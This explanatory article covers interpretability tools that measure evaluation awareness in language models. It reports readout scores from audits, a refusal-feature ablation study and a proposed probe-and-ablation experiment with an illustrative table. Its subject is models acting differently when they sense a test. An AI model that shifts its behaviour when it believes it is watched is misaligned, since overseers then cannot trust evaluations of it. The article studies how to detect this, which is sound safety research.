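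Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward building tools that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic trained one of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, to translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

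Anthropic also uses internal readouts to score evaluation awareness in its audits of new models. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of audit transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did in 36%. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. This criticism is fair, because the score reflects a judge's opinion that awareness influenced a choice and doesn't show what the model would have done without it.

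### Using both kinds of test

Researchers can fill that gap by combining black-box tests with changes to the activations. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. If the statement is present half the time, this drop corresponds to a dependence of at least 0.33 bits, which a black-box tester could have found.

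Goel and colleagues looked inside the model and identified a single feature, related to refusal, that reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93% when the harmful statement was present. If accuracy without the statement stays at 100%, the minimum dependence falls to about 0.04 bits. Most of the statement's effect therefore seems to depend on that feature, although the researchers describe their work as preliminary.

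The same approach could help explain why Garg and colleagues' safety-review note increased refusals.

1. Use a probe or another readout to look for features that the note changes inside the model, such as a representation of being tested.
2. Add the note or a placebo to new prompts at random and compare the refusal rates.
3. Repeat the comparison while removing the probe's direction from the activations, and again while removing a random direction.

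Probing first can also save many queries when there are several possible cues. If it reduces 20 candidates to two, the black-box tests for a ten-point effect take about 1,900 responses instead of almost 30,000. But the cue that matters most may not be the easiest to read from the activations, so it makes sense to keep some queries for cues the probe didn't suggest.

The results of the second and third steps might look like this.

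| Change to the activations | Refusals with the placebo | Refusals with the safety-review note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 82% |
| Remove the evaluation direction | 75% | 77% |
| Remove a random direction | 75% | 82% |

Here the note raises refusals by seven points, but only by two when the evaluation direction is missing. This would suggest that most of the effect depends on the model representing the situation as a test. If the increase were still seven points without that direction, the reminder of the rules would be a more likely explanation, or the probe might have found the wrong direction.

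Detecting the five-point reduction with 80% power takes about 8,800 responses, four times as many as detecting a simple five-point difference, because the tester is comparing two differences. If removing the evaluation direction also changed refusals in the placebo column, the intervention would be affecting the model's tendency to refuse in general, and the note's smaller effect would be harder to interpret.
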